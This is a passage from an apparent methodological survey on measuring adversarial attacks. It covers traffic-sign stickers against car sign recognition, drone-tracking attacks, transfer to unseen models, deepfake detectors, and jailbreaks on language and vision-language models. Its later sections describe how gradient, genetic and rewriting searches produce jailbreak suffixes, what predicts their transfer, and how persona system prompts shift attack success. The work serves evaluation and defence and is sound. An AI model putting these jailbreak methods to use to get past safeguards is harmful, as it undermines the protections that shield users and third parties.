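If a car remembers the signs it detects, one detection is enough to put a sign on the display. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once.

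Suppose the car can detect a clean sign from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs to see the sign for a time $t$ to memorize it. It covers a distance $vt$ in that time, so it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to memorize the sign on the way. Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate at chance $j$. If the chances are independent, the system-level success rates are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

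The second formula is one minus the probability that the false sign fails every time.

A tester usually measures success in $n$ distance ranges, such as every 5 metres, that do not line up with the $m$ chances. If the ranges are equally long, each contains $m/n$ chances, so its measured rate $F_i$ enters the product that many times:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - F_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

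Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding on each of five frames. If it is a hiding attack that must succeed on all five, its system-level success rate is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. If it is an appearing attack that needs to succeed on only one, its rate is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%, although the average success rate per frame is 50% in both cases.

The formula also affects how to interpret the car-park test, because a slower car has more chances to memorize a sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorize it, and an attack has a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance. At 30 mph the car has about 4.5 chances, and the attack hides the sign on 62% of drives. At 5 mph it has about 27 chances, and the attack hides the sign on 6%. If the formula is right, testing at 5 mph underestimates how well hiding attacks work at road speeds, and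 some that failed the test might work there.

### Rescoring old attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formulas to printed versions of the published attacks. They measured per-frame success at distances of up to 30 metres, then averaged the system-level result over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Target | Success per frame | System-level success |
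|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | The model it was made on | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | The model it was made on | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | The model it was made on | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | Six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and an average over all distances conceals its weakness at close range. The new scores depend heavily on $t$, the time a car needs to memorize a sign, which nobody knows exactly. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

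Rescoring can also reverse a comparison. On the model SIB was made on, its hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but the hiding version's system-level rate was 45.1%, against 87.6% for the appearing version. On other models the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%, respectively. SIB also introduced a pattern within a pattern to make false signs work at more distances. Adding this pattern to RP2 raised its success per frame by more than 20%, but its system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because almost any appearing attack already succeeds at least once during an approach.

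These are calculated rates for research models, not results from commercial cars. They show how much the choice of measure matters if a car memorizes signs the way the formulas assume.

### Whether memorization explains the failures

Memorization was probably not the main obstacle to the attacks. All six attacks failed on C1 in all 18 runs, although C1 does not memorize signs, and both successes were on C2, which memorizes stop signs. Something else must have protected C1. Most likely the stickers did not transfer to its detector, and the same could be true of C3 and C4.

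One car without memorization can't show whether memorization explains the low rate on real cars, because the cars differ in many other ways. Wang and Xie's team call memorization "one potential major factor" and leave the causes open. They also point out that the rescored transfer rate of 12.6% is close to the rate on real cars. But poor transfer alone would also produce a low rate, so the similarity doesn't favour either explanation.

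The independence assumption is also doubtful. By the earlier numbers, C2 had about 27 chances per drive at 5 mph, or about 81 in three drives, and two of the attacks beat all of them. If the chances were independent, even an attack that succeeded 99% of the time at each one would beat all 81 less than half the time. The chances are more likely linked, so that a sticker works or fails throughout the approach depending on whether it suits the car's detector. The results fit this, since every combination either always worked or never did.

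If the chances aren't independent, the formulas give only one value in the range of possible success rates. A hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its lowest rate at any single chance, and an appearing attack's can't fall below its highest. With 50% success at each of five chances, hiding can succeed anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time and appearing anywhere from 50% to 100%. Appearing is still at least as easy as hiding, but the 94-point gap under independence could shrink to zero.

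The formulas also treat the share of fooled frames as the probability that the attack defeats one opportunity to detect the object. That may be wrong for a car that needs detections in several frames. If the car has to detect a sign in most of ten consecutive frames, an attack that reliably fools six of the ten succeeds every time, rather than 60% of the time.

A tester could separate the two explanations on C2, C3 and C4 by adapting the memorization test. The tester parks the car at a chosen distance, shows it the attacked sign for one second, hides the sign and drives past. If the car then displays the sign, the attack failed at that distance. The tester repeats this at other distances, clearing the car's memory each time. A sticker that fails at only one or two distances would have worked if the car did not memorize signs, but one that fails at every distance does not transfer.

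### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A stop sign missing from the dashboard does harm only if the car then fails to stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, examined that step in simulation. The researchers printed attacked stop signs and filmed them along a road from 45 metres away down to 4. They calculated how often four object detectors found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. A driving simulator then dropped detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a route planner and the steering and brake controls. An attack counted as successful if the car crossed the stop line.

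None of the five attack-detector combinations made the car cross the line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the best one succeeded in 71.2% of frames. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had not lost the sign when the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure also includes errors that the sticker did not cause. It comes from testing RP2 on the detector YOLO v2, which never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres, a distance that covers five of the nine ranges. Averaged in the same way, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the sticker added less than five points. The 56.8% for RP2 in the later study comes from the same measurements and has the same problem. The product formula largely avoids this problem, because a range with 100% success only multiplies the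 result by 1.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances between the point where the detector can first pick up the sign and the point where it is too late to brake. They also trained on each sign size in proportion to how often a moving car's camera would record it. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. In one case, raising the success rate per frame from 41.0% to 62.3% took the car from stopping in all ten runs to stopping in none.

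Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the rest of the car. At 35 mph, the original version of that attack never made the car cross the line when the car braked hard, at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it crossed the line in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another. Another older attack, a T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian, led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign, and more often at higher speeds.

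This simulated car discards a sign after the detector misses it for several frames in a row, whereas C2, C3 and C4 do not. An attack that makes the tracker lose the sign just before the braking point could therefore work on the simulated car but fail on a car that has already stored the sign after detecting it from farther away.

### Other tests of complete products

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a commercial car past altered speed-limit signs. They made about 1,500 candidates, showed them on a television at different distances and angles, kept those that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views, and printed a small set of them. The car did several laps of a test track at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers read the sign system's output from the car's internal data network.

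About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers printed only the most promising candidates, so the 40% rate does not apply to ordinary altered signs. Still, the result shows that fixed attacks can persist on a real car at road speeds, which the car-park study could not test.

The result also depends on what the researchers counted as a successful attack. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no sign at all, arguing that ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. Wang and Xie's team counted the same outcome as a success because they were testing whether stickers could hide signs. Morgulis and colleagues did count it as a success when a sign froze the recognition system for about a minute. Anyone repeating the test should also record how often clean signs freeze the system.

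A more recent test supports the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or logos but that cars recognize as road signs. They drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each scenario, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. A false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign appeared on the display in 97% of passes. The test covered only those two cars and two types of sign.

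A car can display a false sign without reacting to it, however. In a driving simulator, the new posters caused a needless stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks caused none. One of the three was the appearing version of SIB, which had scored 87.6% on the formula. The simulated car recognised its false sign only at short range, too late to affect the driving. The appearing formula counts a late detection as a success, so it is better suited to testing attacks on a dashboard display than on a braking system.

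Drones add another complication, because the attack changes where the camera goes. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns printed on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. These drones adjust their distance to keep the person the same size in the picture. The pattern makes the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer. As it approaches, the camera records the pattern in more detail, and the attack has to keep working on each new view.

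The researchers tested three commercial drones in ten flights each and judged success by the final distance from the person. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, came within 9 metres (close enough for a net gun) in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. A single success rate for this drone would mean little without the distance that counts as success. Two lighter drones, starting at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones.

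*Beyond Crash* (2026) judges an attack by where the vehicle ends up. The attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patterns that steer it. In simulation, the car reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker keeps adjusting the display to the car's movements, so this does not test a fixed attack.

Few studies have tested real products, and the same group at the University of California, Irvine, took part in the car-park, stop-line, poster and drone studies. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-line result to argue for more tests that use real hardware and let the vehicle's response affect what its camera records next.

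### Defining success for another product

A definition of system-level success should name an outcome that someone outside the system would notice, and say by when it has to happen. The tester then has to find out how the product turns many model outputs into that outcome:

| Product | Attacker's goal | System-level success | How often the model must err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign display that memorizes | Hide a speed limit | The limit is not on display when the car passes the sign | At every chance |
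| Sign display that memorizes | Show a false limit | The false limit appears on the display | Once |
| Car that brakes for stop signs | Cause a needless stop | The car stops where there is no stop sign | Early enough, and perhaps for several frames |
| Drone that follows a person | Bring the drone within reach | The drone ends up within 9 metres | Repeatedly, as the view changes |
| Site that blocks pirated video | Keep a boxing match online | The match plays to the end | At every check |

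Suppose a video site checks a three-hour stream once a minute and cuts it off after one match with the original. If a pirated, altered video has a 99% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has only a 16% chance of passing all 180. If the alteration instead tends to work for a whole stream or fail for a whole stream, that chance could be close to 99%. Testers can find out which applies by running whole streams, and they should count how many streams finish rather than how many checks are passed.

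Product manuals rarely explain how a system combines its outputs, but a tester can often work it out with clean inputs, as Wang and Xie's team did by hiding the sign. For the video site, the tester could insert ten seconds of the original match into an unrelated stream and see whether the site cuts off the stream. Running these checks before the attack test also shows what the tester has to reset between runs, such as the car's memory or the account's history of violations.

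The tester should decide in advance how to count a freeze, a delayed response or no response, and report how often each occurs with and without the attack. Readers who would count them differently can then recalculate the success rate. In Morgulis's track tests, for example, someone worried about cars missing speed limits could count "no reaction" as a successful attack.

A tester who has only the model can estimate system-level success from the success rates in each distance range. The tester should report the estimate with the assumed speed, the assumed time to memorize an input, and the range of results possible if the chances are not independent. For the attack with 50% success at each of five chances, the tester would report 3.1% for hiding, with a range of 0% to 50%.

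## Testing transfer to models the attacker has not seen

The stickers in the car-park test probably failed because they did not transfer from public detectors to the ones carmakers use. Anyone who attacks a commercial product without access to its model faces the same problem. The measured transfer rate depends heavily on how the test is set up, and the same attack method can appear to transfer 80% of the time or 11%, depending on the targets.

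### Similar and dissimilar targets

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, re-tested 12 published attack methods, most of them designed to transfer well. They made the attacks on seven image classifiers and tried them on 18, a group that includes the seven. The 18 are of four types:

- Convolutional networks (CNNs) scan a picture with small filters.
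- Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and compare the patches with each other.
- Spiking networks pass signals as separate pulses. The ones in this test were converted from trained CNNs.
- Dynamic networks look at a shrunken picture first and then examine parts of it until they are confident.

The table averages the published transfer rates for attacks made on ResNet-50, a CNN. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 16/255.

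| Attack method | Three other CNNs | Seven transformers | Four spiking networks | Three dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34% | 3% | 45% | 8% |
| TI | 29% | 5% | 48% | 26% |
| SGM | 71% | 16% | 69% | 24% |
| LinBP | 80% | 11% | 83% | 23% |

Earlier studies mostly used CNNs as both surrogates and targets. Doing the same here would rank LinBP first and TI last of the four methods, but SGM beats LinBP on transformers, and TI is the best of the four on dynamic networks. Testing on targets similar to the surrogate inflates the transfer rate and can also make a method look best when others do better on different architectures.

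A high transfer rate to an unrelated model doesn't prove that the two models share a pattern. Attacks made on a transformer often fooled the spiking networks too, in one case on 80% of pictures, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to the spiking networks being fragile. Testing with random noise of the same size, the control suggested earlier for random forests, would show how much of that success required an attack.

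### What the transfer rate is a share of

Yu and colleagues use a measure called the fooling rate. If $P$ pictures fool the source model and $Q$ of those also fool the target, then

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{Q}{P}$$

A fooling rate calculated only on pictures that fooled the source model leaves out the attack's failures there, so it can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose attack A fools the source on 40% of pictures and 75% of those fool the target, while attack B fools the source on every picture and half of them fool the target. A has the higher fooling rate, but it fools the target on 30% of all pictures, while B does so on 50%. Someone assessing harm needs the share of all pictures that fool the target.

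The fooling rate also includes mistakes that the target would have made anyway. All seven source models classified the 5,000 test pictures correctly, but the other 11 targets may have got some of them wrong without an attack. Such mistakes hardly affect a rate of 80%, but they could account for much of a rate of 3% or 8%. Reporting the attack gain avoids this problem. Keeping only the pictures that every target gets right is simpler, but it selects easy pictures, which are probably harder to attack, so this may understate transfer.

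### Any error or a chosen one

Yu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, picking one of the 999 wrong classes at random for each picture. On the source model, these worked about as often as untargeted attacks. On other models, the transfer rate was close to zero for most methods and targets. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, so it has far more ways to succeed on a model whose errors differ slightly from the source model's.

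An untargeted transfer rate counts any wrong answer, so it is almost useless for estimating how often an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer out of many will succeed. For a spammer attacking a filter with two possible answers, the targeted and untargeted rates are the same, because the only possible error on a spam message is "not spam".

### One score for many targets

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from 18 target models. The first is to average the models' outputs and test whether the attack fools this combined model. The second is to count how many of the 18 models an attacked picture fools. The third is to report the share of attacked pictures that fool all 18.

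The most successful attacks in the study were made on a transformer. They fooled the combined model on 36.6% of pictures and an average of 9.4 of the 18 models, and 5.6% of pictures fooled all 18. Plain PGD made on ResNet-50 fooled an average of 4.2 models, including ResNet-50 itself, and only 0.1% of its pictures fooled all 18.

The average number of models fooled and the share of pictures that fool every model can rank attacks differently. Among attacks made on ResNet-50, LinBP fools more models on average than SGM (8.3 against 7.7), but SGM has more than twice as many pictures that fool all of them (1.2% against 0.5%). Successes also cluster on certain pictures. With an average of 9.4 models fooled out of 18, fewer than one picture in 100,000 would fool every model if successes were independent, but about one in 18 did. Because some pictures are easy to attack on any model, a test on a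 handful of pictures may by chance give a very high or very low rate.

An attacker who must get one image past several different filters in a row needs it to fool all of them, so the strictest score fits that attacker. For an attacker facing a single unknown model, the tester can use the persistence formula with models as the conditions, listing the possible models, giving each a probability, and averaging the success rates with those weights.

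### How many attacks to make

Many attacks start from a random point, so two runs of the same method can produce attacks of very different strength. If each run has a 10% chance of producing an attack that transfers, a tester who makes 20 attacks and reports the best one has an 88% chance of reporting a transferable attack, while a tester who makes only one has a 90% chance of reporting that the method doesn't transfer.

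The average over runs describes an attacker who gets one try at the target, while the best of $n$ runs describes one who can try $n$ attacks and keep the one that works, as a user of a public chatbot often can. The tester should report both, along with $n$, and should choose the best run on one set of inputs and measure it on another, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

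A few failed runs are weak evidence that an attack does not transfer. If three runs all fail, the attack's true success rate per run could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% if 100 runs all fail.

Surrogate training starts from a random initialization, so a surrogate with the same design and training data as the target is still a different model. Testers often treat such a surrogate as white-box access, which hides the drop in attack success that comes from training a second time.

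### Data, design and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, first tried to test large companies' models through their public interfaces. They did not know how to train the surrogate because they couldn't see the companies' data, the model design, or how many examples of each class the companies had used. Their DUMB scheme varies these three things, and its name stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance.

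| Case | Data source | Model design | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

Class balance matters most where one class is rare. Few real comments are hateful, so a company may copy or generate extra hateful examples before training its filter, while the attacker trains a model on the raw mix. The two models may then have different decision boundaries even though they do the same task.

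The researchers used three two-class image tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, checked them by hand and kept 10,000 from each. They trained three model designs at four levels of class balance, then ran seven published attacks and six simple image transformations, about 13,000 tests in all.

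Mismatches in data, design and balance all reduced attack success noticeably. Attacks were easier when the picture belonged to the rarer class. Simple image transformations, which need no surrogate, also worked well. A transfer test should include them, because if blurring a picture works as well as a computed change, the surrogate has added nothing.

Alecci and colleagues point out that a real attacker doesn't know which case applies. A tester who reports only C1 assumes an attacker who guessed everything right. Their C1 also covers two attackers, one who has obtained the victim's system and one who used the same popular dataset and design. The second has only a retrained copy, so a tester should split C1 into these two cases.

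### Deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, by Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), applied the scheme to detectors that decide whether a face in a picture is real or synthetic. They kept the classes balanced, which leaves C1, C3, C5 and C7. They used five detectors and two datasets, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-V2. The attacks were FGSM (the one-step attack behind the panda picture), PGD, and FPBA, which also alters the picture's frequency patterns and was designed to fool such detectors. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 9/255.

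They also trained defended versions of each detector, mixing 20% attacked pictures into the training data. The table gives each attack's success rate against the undefended detectors and then against detectors trained on the other two attacks, so the attack in each row is new to the defended detectors.

| Attack | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 89.8% → 39.5% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 66.7% → 72.9% |
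| FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 56.5% → 38.9% | 48.4% → 55.5% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 59.9% → 39.9% | 45.5% → 64.1% | 51.5% → 66.2% |

When the data matched (C1 and C3), the defence more than halved the success rates of PGD and FPBA in C1 and cut all the other success rates by about a third or more. When the data didn't match, the defended detectors made more errors than the undefended ones in all six comparisons.

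Even after training on all three attacks, the average success rate across the attacks in C5 was 59.1% with the defence, against 53.0% without it. Training on FGSM alone was worse, with success at about 66% in both mismatched cases. A few versions helped a little. In C7, detectors trained on FPBA attacks made on several designs gave the lowest rate, 48.9%, against 55.8% undefended. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the traces of the attacks they trained on.

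An ordinary check on unattacked pictures would have missed this, because adversarial training raised the average AUC on Celeb-DF-V2 from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. The team also reports a "mitigation rate" for each defence, but some values don't match the attack success rates. For one version in C5, attack success rose from 53.0% to 58.4% while the mitigation rate was a positive 10.3%. Averaging relative reductions over detectors and attacks could produce this mismatch, so it is safer to rely on the success rates.

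Three features of the design affect how far the figures go:

- The mismatch is in the pictures under attack. Serrano and colleagues trained all the detectors and surrogates on FaceForensics++ and then attacked pictures from Celeb-DF-V2. In the original scheme, attacker and defender train on different data. This may understate the difficulty for a real attacker, whose surrogate would come from other data as well.
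- The success rate counts every misclassified picture, including those the detector would have got wrong anyway. An AUC near 80% usually goes with an error rate of at least a quarter, so in C5 and C7 the attack gain may be only half of the stated success rate. On a balanced task with two answers, 50% is also what guessing would give.
- The researchers made the attacks on undefended detectors and kept them fixed. The 1.1% success rate in C1 after training on all three attacks therefore doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

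In C5 the surrogate and the undefended target appear to be the same trained model, and PGD computes a new change for each picture, so it would normally succeed on nearly all of them, but it succeeded on only 65.1%. Until someone explains this, the rise in errors after adversarial training is better supported than the exact rates in the mismatched cases.

### Jailbreak suffixes and the models that resist them

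The best-known transfer claim for language models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023). Its method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The strings usually look like nonsense. Zou and colleagues generated these strings using small open models and reported that they also worked on commercial ones, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Many readers concluded that one string would jailbreak almost any model.

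Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that conclusion on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*). They call the string a "trigger". Six of the models had preference training, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. The others had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example answers.

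| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Commercial models and open models without preference training | 13 open models, six with preference training |
| Requests used to make the trigger | 25 at random from a set with many near-duplicates | 25 from a more varied subset |
| What counts as success | The response contains no listed refusal phrase | A classifier, Llama-Guard, labels the response harmful |
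| Result | Success on several models not used to make the trigger | Some success on a few models, none on average on several preference-trained ones |

Meade and colleagues made three triggers from each of the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective. Some triggers transferred to models without preference training, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to all such models. On three of the preference-trained models (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B), the average gain over the same request without a trigger was zero. That average covers the 25 requests used to make the triggers, where the triggers should do best.

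The two teams' measurements mostly agree where they overlap. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the original results with the original judge, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They avoid drawing conclusions about commercial models, since a company may have blocked these triggers or put filters around its model. Their results contradict the interpretation that transfer is reliable, and the two teams' results seem to differ mainly because they chose different targets.

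The older method of checking replies against a list of refusal phrases tends to inflate results, because it counts a reply that rambles without apologising as a success. Llama-Guard catches some of these cases, but it checks only whether a reply is harmful, and a harmful reply may still be useless to the person who asked.

The re-test has its own upward bias, because Meade and colleagues set negative gains to zero before averaging. If three triggers change the success rate by +4, 0 and −4 points, the true average is zero but the reported average is 1.3. Reported averages of zero are therefore more convincing, since they mean that no trigger showed any gain, but small positive averages are slightly inflated.

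Making triggers on the preference-trained models didn't help either. None of the nine source sets produced triggers that transferred consistently, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But many of these attacks had hardly worked on the model they were made for. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average gain was 4 points across three triggers, and the search had stopped after 24 hours. An attack that fails on its source model can't show whether attacks transfer, and the denominator of its retention is close to zero. A tester should mark such cases "no working attack" and leave them out of the transfer average.

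### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

Three triggers per source is too few to learn why some transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests by changing only the random start, or 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They tested each suffix on its own request and the other 99, nearly a million combinations per model. A language model judged the responses, and a person agreed with it on 98.65% of the 2,000 they checked.

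Their main measurement uses the model's internal representations. They average these over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and call the difference the refusal direction:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Earlier work had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that removing it suppresses refusals. For a request $p$ and suffix $s$, the suffix push is the amount by which the suffix moves the representation away from refusal:

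$$\text{push}(p,s) = a(p)\cdot v \;-\; a(p+s)\cdot v$$

Here $a(p)$ is the representation of the request alone, and $a(p+s)$ is the representation with the suffix attached. The researchers also measured how closely $a(p)$ lines up with $v$, how far the suffix moves the representation in other directions, and how similar two requests are in meaning.

Push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5, 32 on Vicuna, 37 on Llama 2 and 3 on Llama 3.2. On Qwen, that would raise a suffix's chance of success from 5% to about 53%. Requests that line up more closely with the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models, and on Vicuna this alignment mattered more than push. Similarity in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success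 on any model.

These are correlations, and push is measured on the target with the suffix already attached. That comes close to measuring whether the model is about to refuse, so push is more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one. Outsiders can't compute it for a commercial model, but the developer could use it to distinguish a suffix that barely failed on a new version from one that had no effect.

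Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen, which was easy to jailbreak, than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. So few succeeded in that second direction that the researchers could find no reliable predictors. They describe the difference as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one, but they tested only one pair of models. The difference could arise because suffixes that work on a resistant model are stronger in general, or because Qwen is vulnerable to almost any suffix.

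When transfer between a resistant model and a weak one is asymmetric, a tester can check whether the source or the target is responsible by attacking the weak model with suffixes made on the resistant model and with suffixes made on a third, equally weak model. If the suffixes from the resistant model succeed more often, the source matters. If both sets do equally well, the asymmetry comes from the target. The tester should report the transfer rate in each direction, because a single rate for the pair hides the difference.

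The suffixes also varied widely. Some failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others, so a test of each suffix on only its own request would count them as failures.

### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to look for images that would make any vision-language model answer harmful requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, including on requests not used to make it. Almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images made on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on the rest.

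They then tested targets increasingly similar to the source model, initializing both models in each pair with the same parameters. Another model rated how harmful and how useful the answers were, and the score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.

| Difference between source and target | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Target had extra training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
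| Target had three passes through the data, source had one | About 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
| Developers trained the target in two stages, the source in one | No transfer |

The attack gained more than 50 points on the model it was made on, but only about 10 after that model was trained for two more passes through the same data. Images made on eight close relatives of a target scored near the maximum on it, except when the target was the model trained in two stages. Schaeffer and colleagues don't define "close" mathematically, so a tester has no criterion for checking in advance whether two models qualify.

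"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" reports that a serious effort largely failed to find such jailbreaks, but does not claim that none exist. Many runs on more than 40 models make this stronger evidence than three failed triggers would be, but they cover only one kind of attack, a single image optimised by gradient to work for many requests.

Gupta and colleagues later identified a mismatch between adapters that would explain these failures. A tester whose model has no adapter therefore shouldn't cite the 2024 result as reassurance.

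When a company builds on a public vision-language model, an attacker can download the original and use it as a surrogate. The company's transfer test should include that original and any other public versions of it, since they are the surrogates most likely to produce adversarial images that work against the company's model.

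## Testing language models across contexts and repeated samples

A company that builds a chatbot on a public model adds instructions of its own, so a jailbreak that works on the public model may fail in the product, or work better there. Suppose a tester removes the question of transfer by using exactly the same model, and freezes the wording of the attack. Five things can still change the ASR:

- System prompt: each company that uses the model writes its own.
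- Conversation history: the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so the same prompt after ten messages about holiday plans is a different input.
- Sampling temperature: this setting controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of words.
- Number of tries: a prompt that fails once may succeed on the fifth attempt.
- Judge: two judges can give different verdicts on the same response.

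A language model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. If the odds between two tokens are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, they are $9^{1/T}$ to 1 at temperature $T$. A model that opens with a refusal 90% of the time at temperature 1 does so about 99% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0.

Commercial services don't guarantee identical responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. A tester who sends each prompt once at temperature 0 may therefore see only one of several possible responses.

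### The same attack under different system prompts

In August 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues, in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), tested how much the system prompt matters. They used 50 harmful requests, seven open models and three types of attack:

- In the rewriting attack, a second language model rewords the request until the target answers it.
- The suffix search adjusts a string at the end of the request, guided by the probabilities that the target gives to its next tokens.
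- The genetic search starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, then combines and mutates them.

The researchers made each attack once, with the model in its default state, and kept it unchanged when they gave the model one of five system prompts. Each prompt describes a personality high in one of psychology's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and none mentions safety or harmful requests. The temperature was 0, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Without an attack, the models answered none of the requests in any state, so the attack gain equals the attack success rate (ASR).

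| Attack | Model | Default ASR | Lowest with a persona | Highest with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Suffix search | Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Suffix search | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Suffix search | Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Genetic search | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| Rewriting | Mistral 7B | 16% | 12% | 26% |

The largest changes are far too big to be due to chance, since one success in 50 requests is consistent with a true success rate of at most about 10%, and 29 in 50 with a rate of at least about 44%.

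Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher ASR than the default. That count is close to what chance would produce, because five personas are compared with one default. If the default were one of six interchangeable states, it would have the highest ASR in about one pairing in six, and some persona would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21. In 11 of the 18 cases, the best persona added four successes or fewer out of 50. Averaged over all the pairings, the ASR was 37.8% in the default state and 38.2% under the personas. The system prompts changed individual results substantially, in both directions, but did not make the models easier to attack overall.

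A persona's effect on ASR depended on the search method and the set of requests. The conscientious persona raised Llama 2 7B's ASR from 2% to 58% under the suffix search but left it at 16% under the genetic search. The jump under the suffix search reappeared when the researchers ran all 520 requests in the collection from which the 50 came (1.5% to 53.9%). On two other collections, the suffix search never worked on that model in any of the six states.

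Rewording a persona also changed the ASR. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them with the suffix search on Llama 2 13B. The traits kept the same order, with openness the most vulnerable and agreeableness the least, which suggests that the meaning of a system prompt has a consistent effect for a single model and attack. But for all five traits, the average ASR over the paraphrases was 6 to 17 points higher than with the original wording, so a test that uses only one wording could be off by that much.

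### Ordinary role prompts

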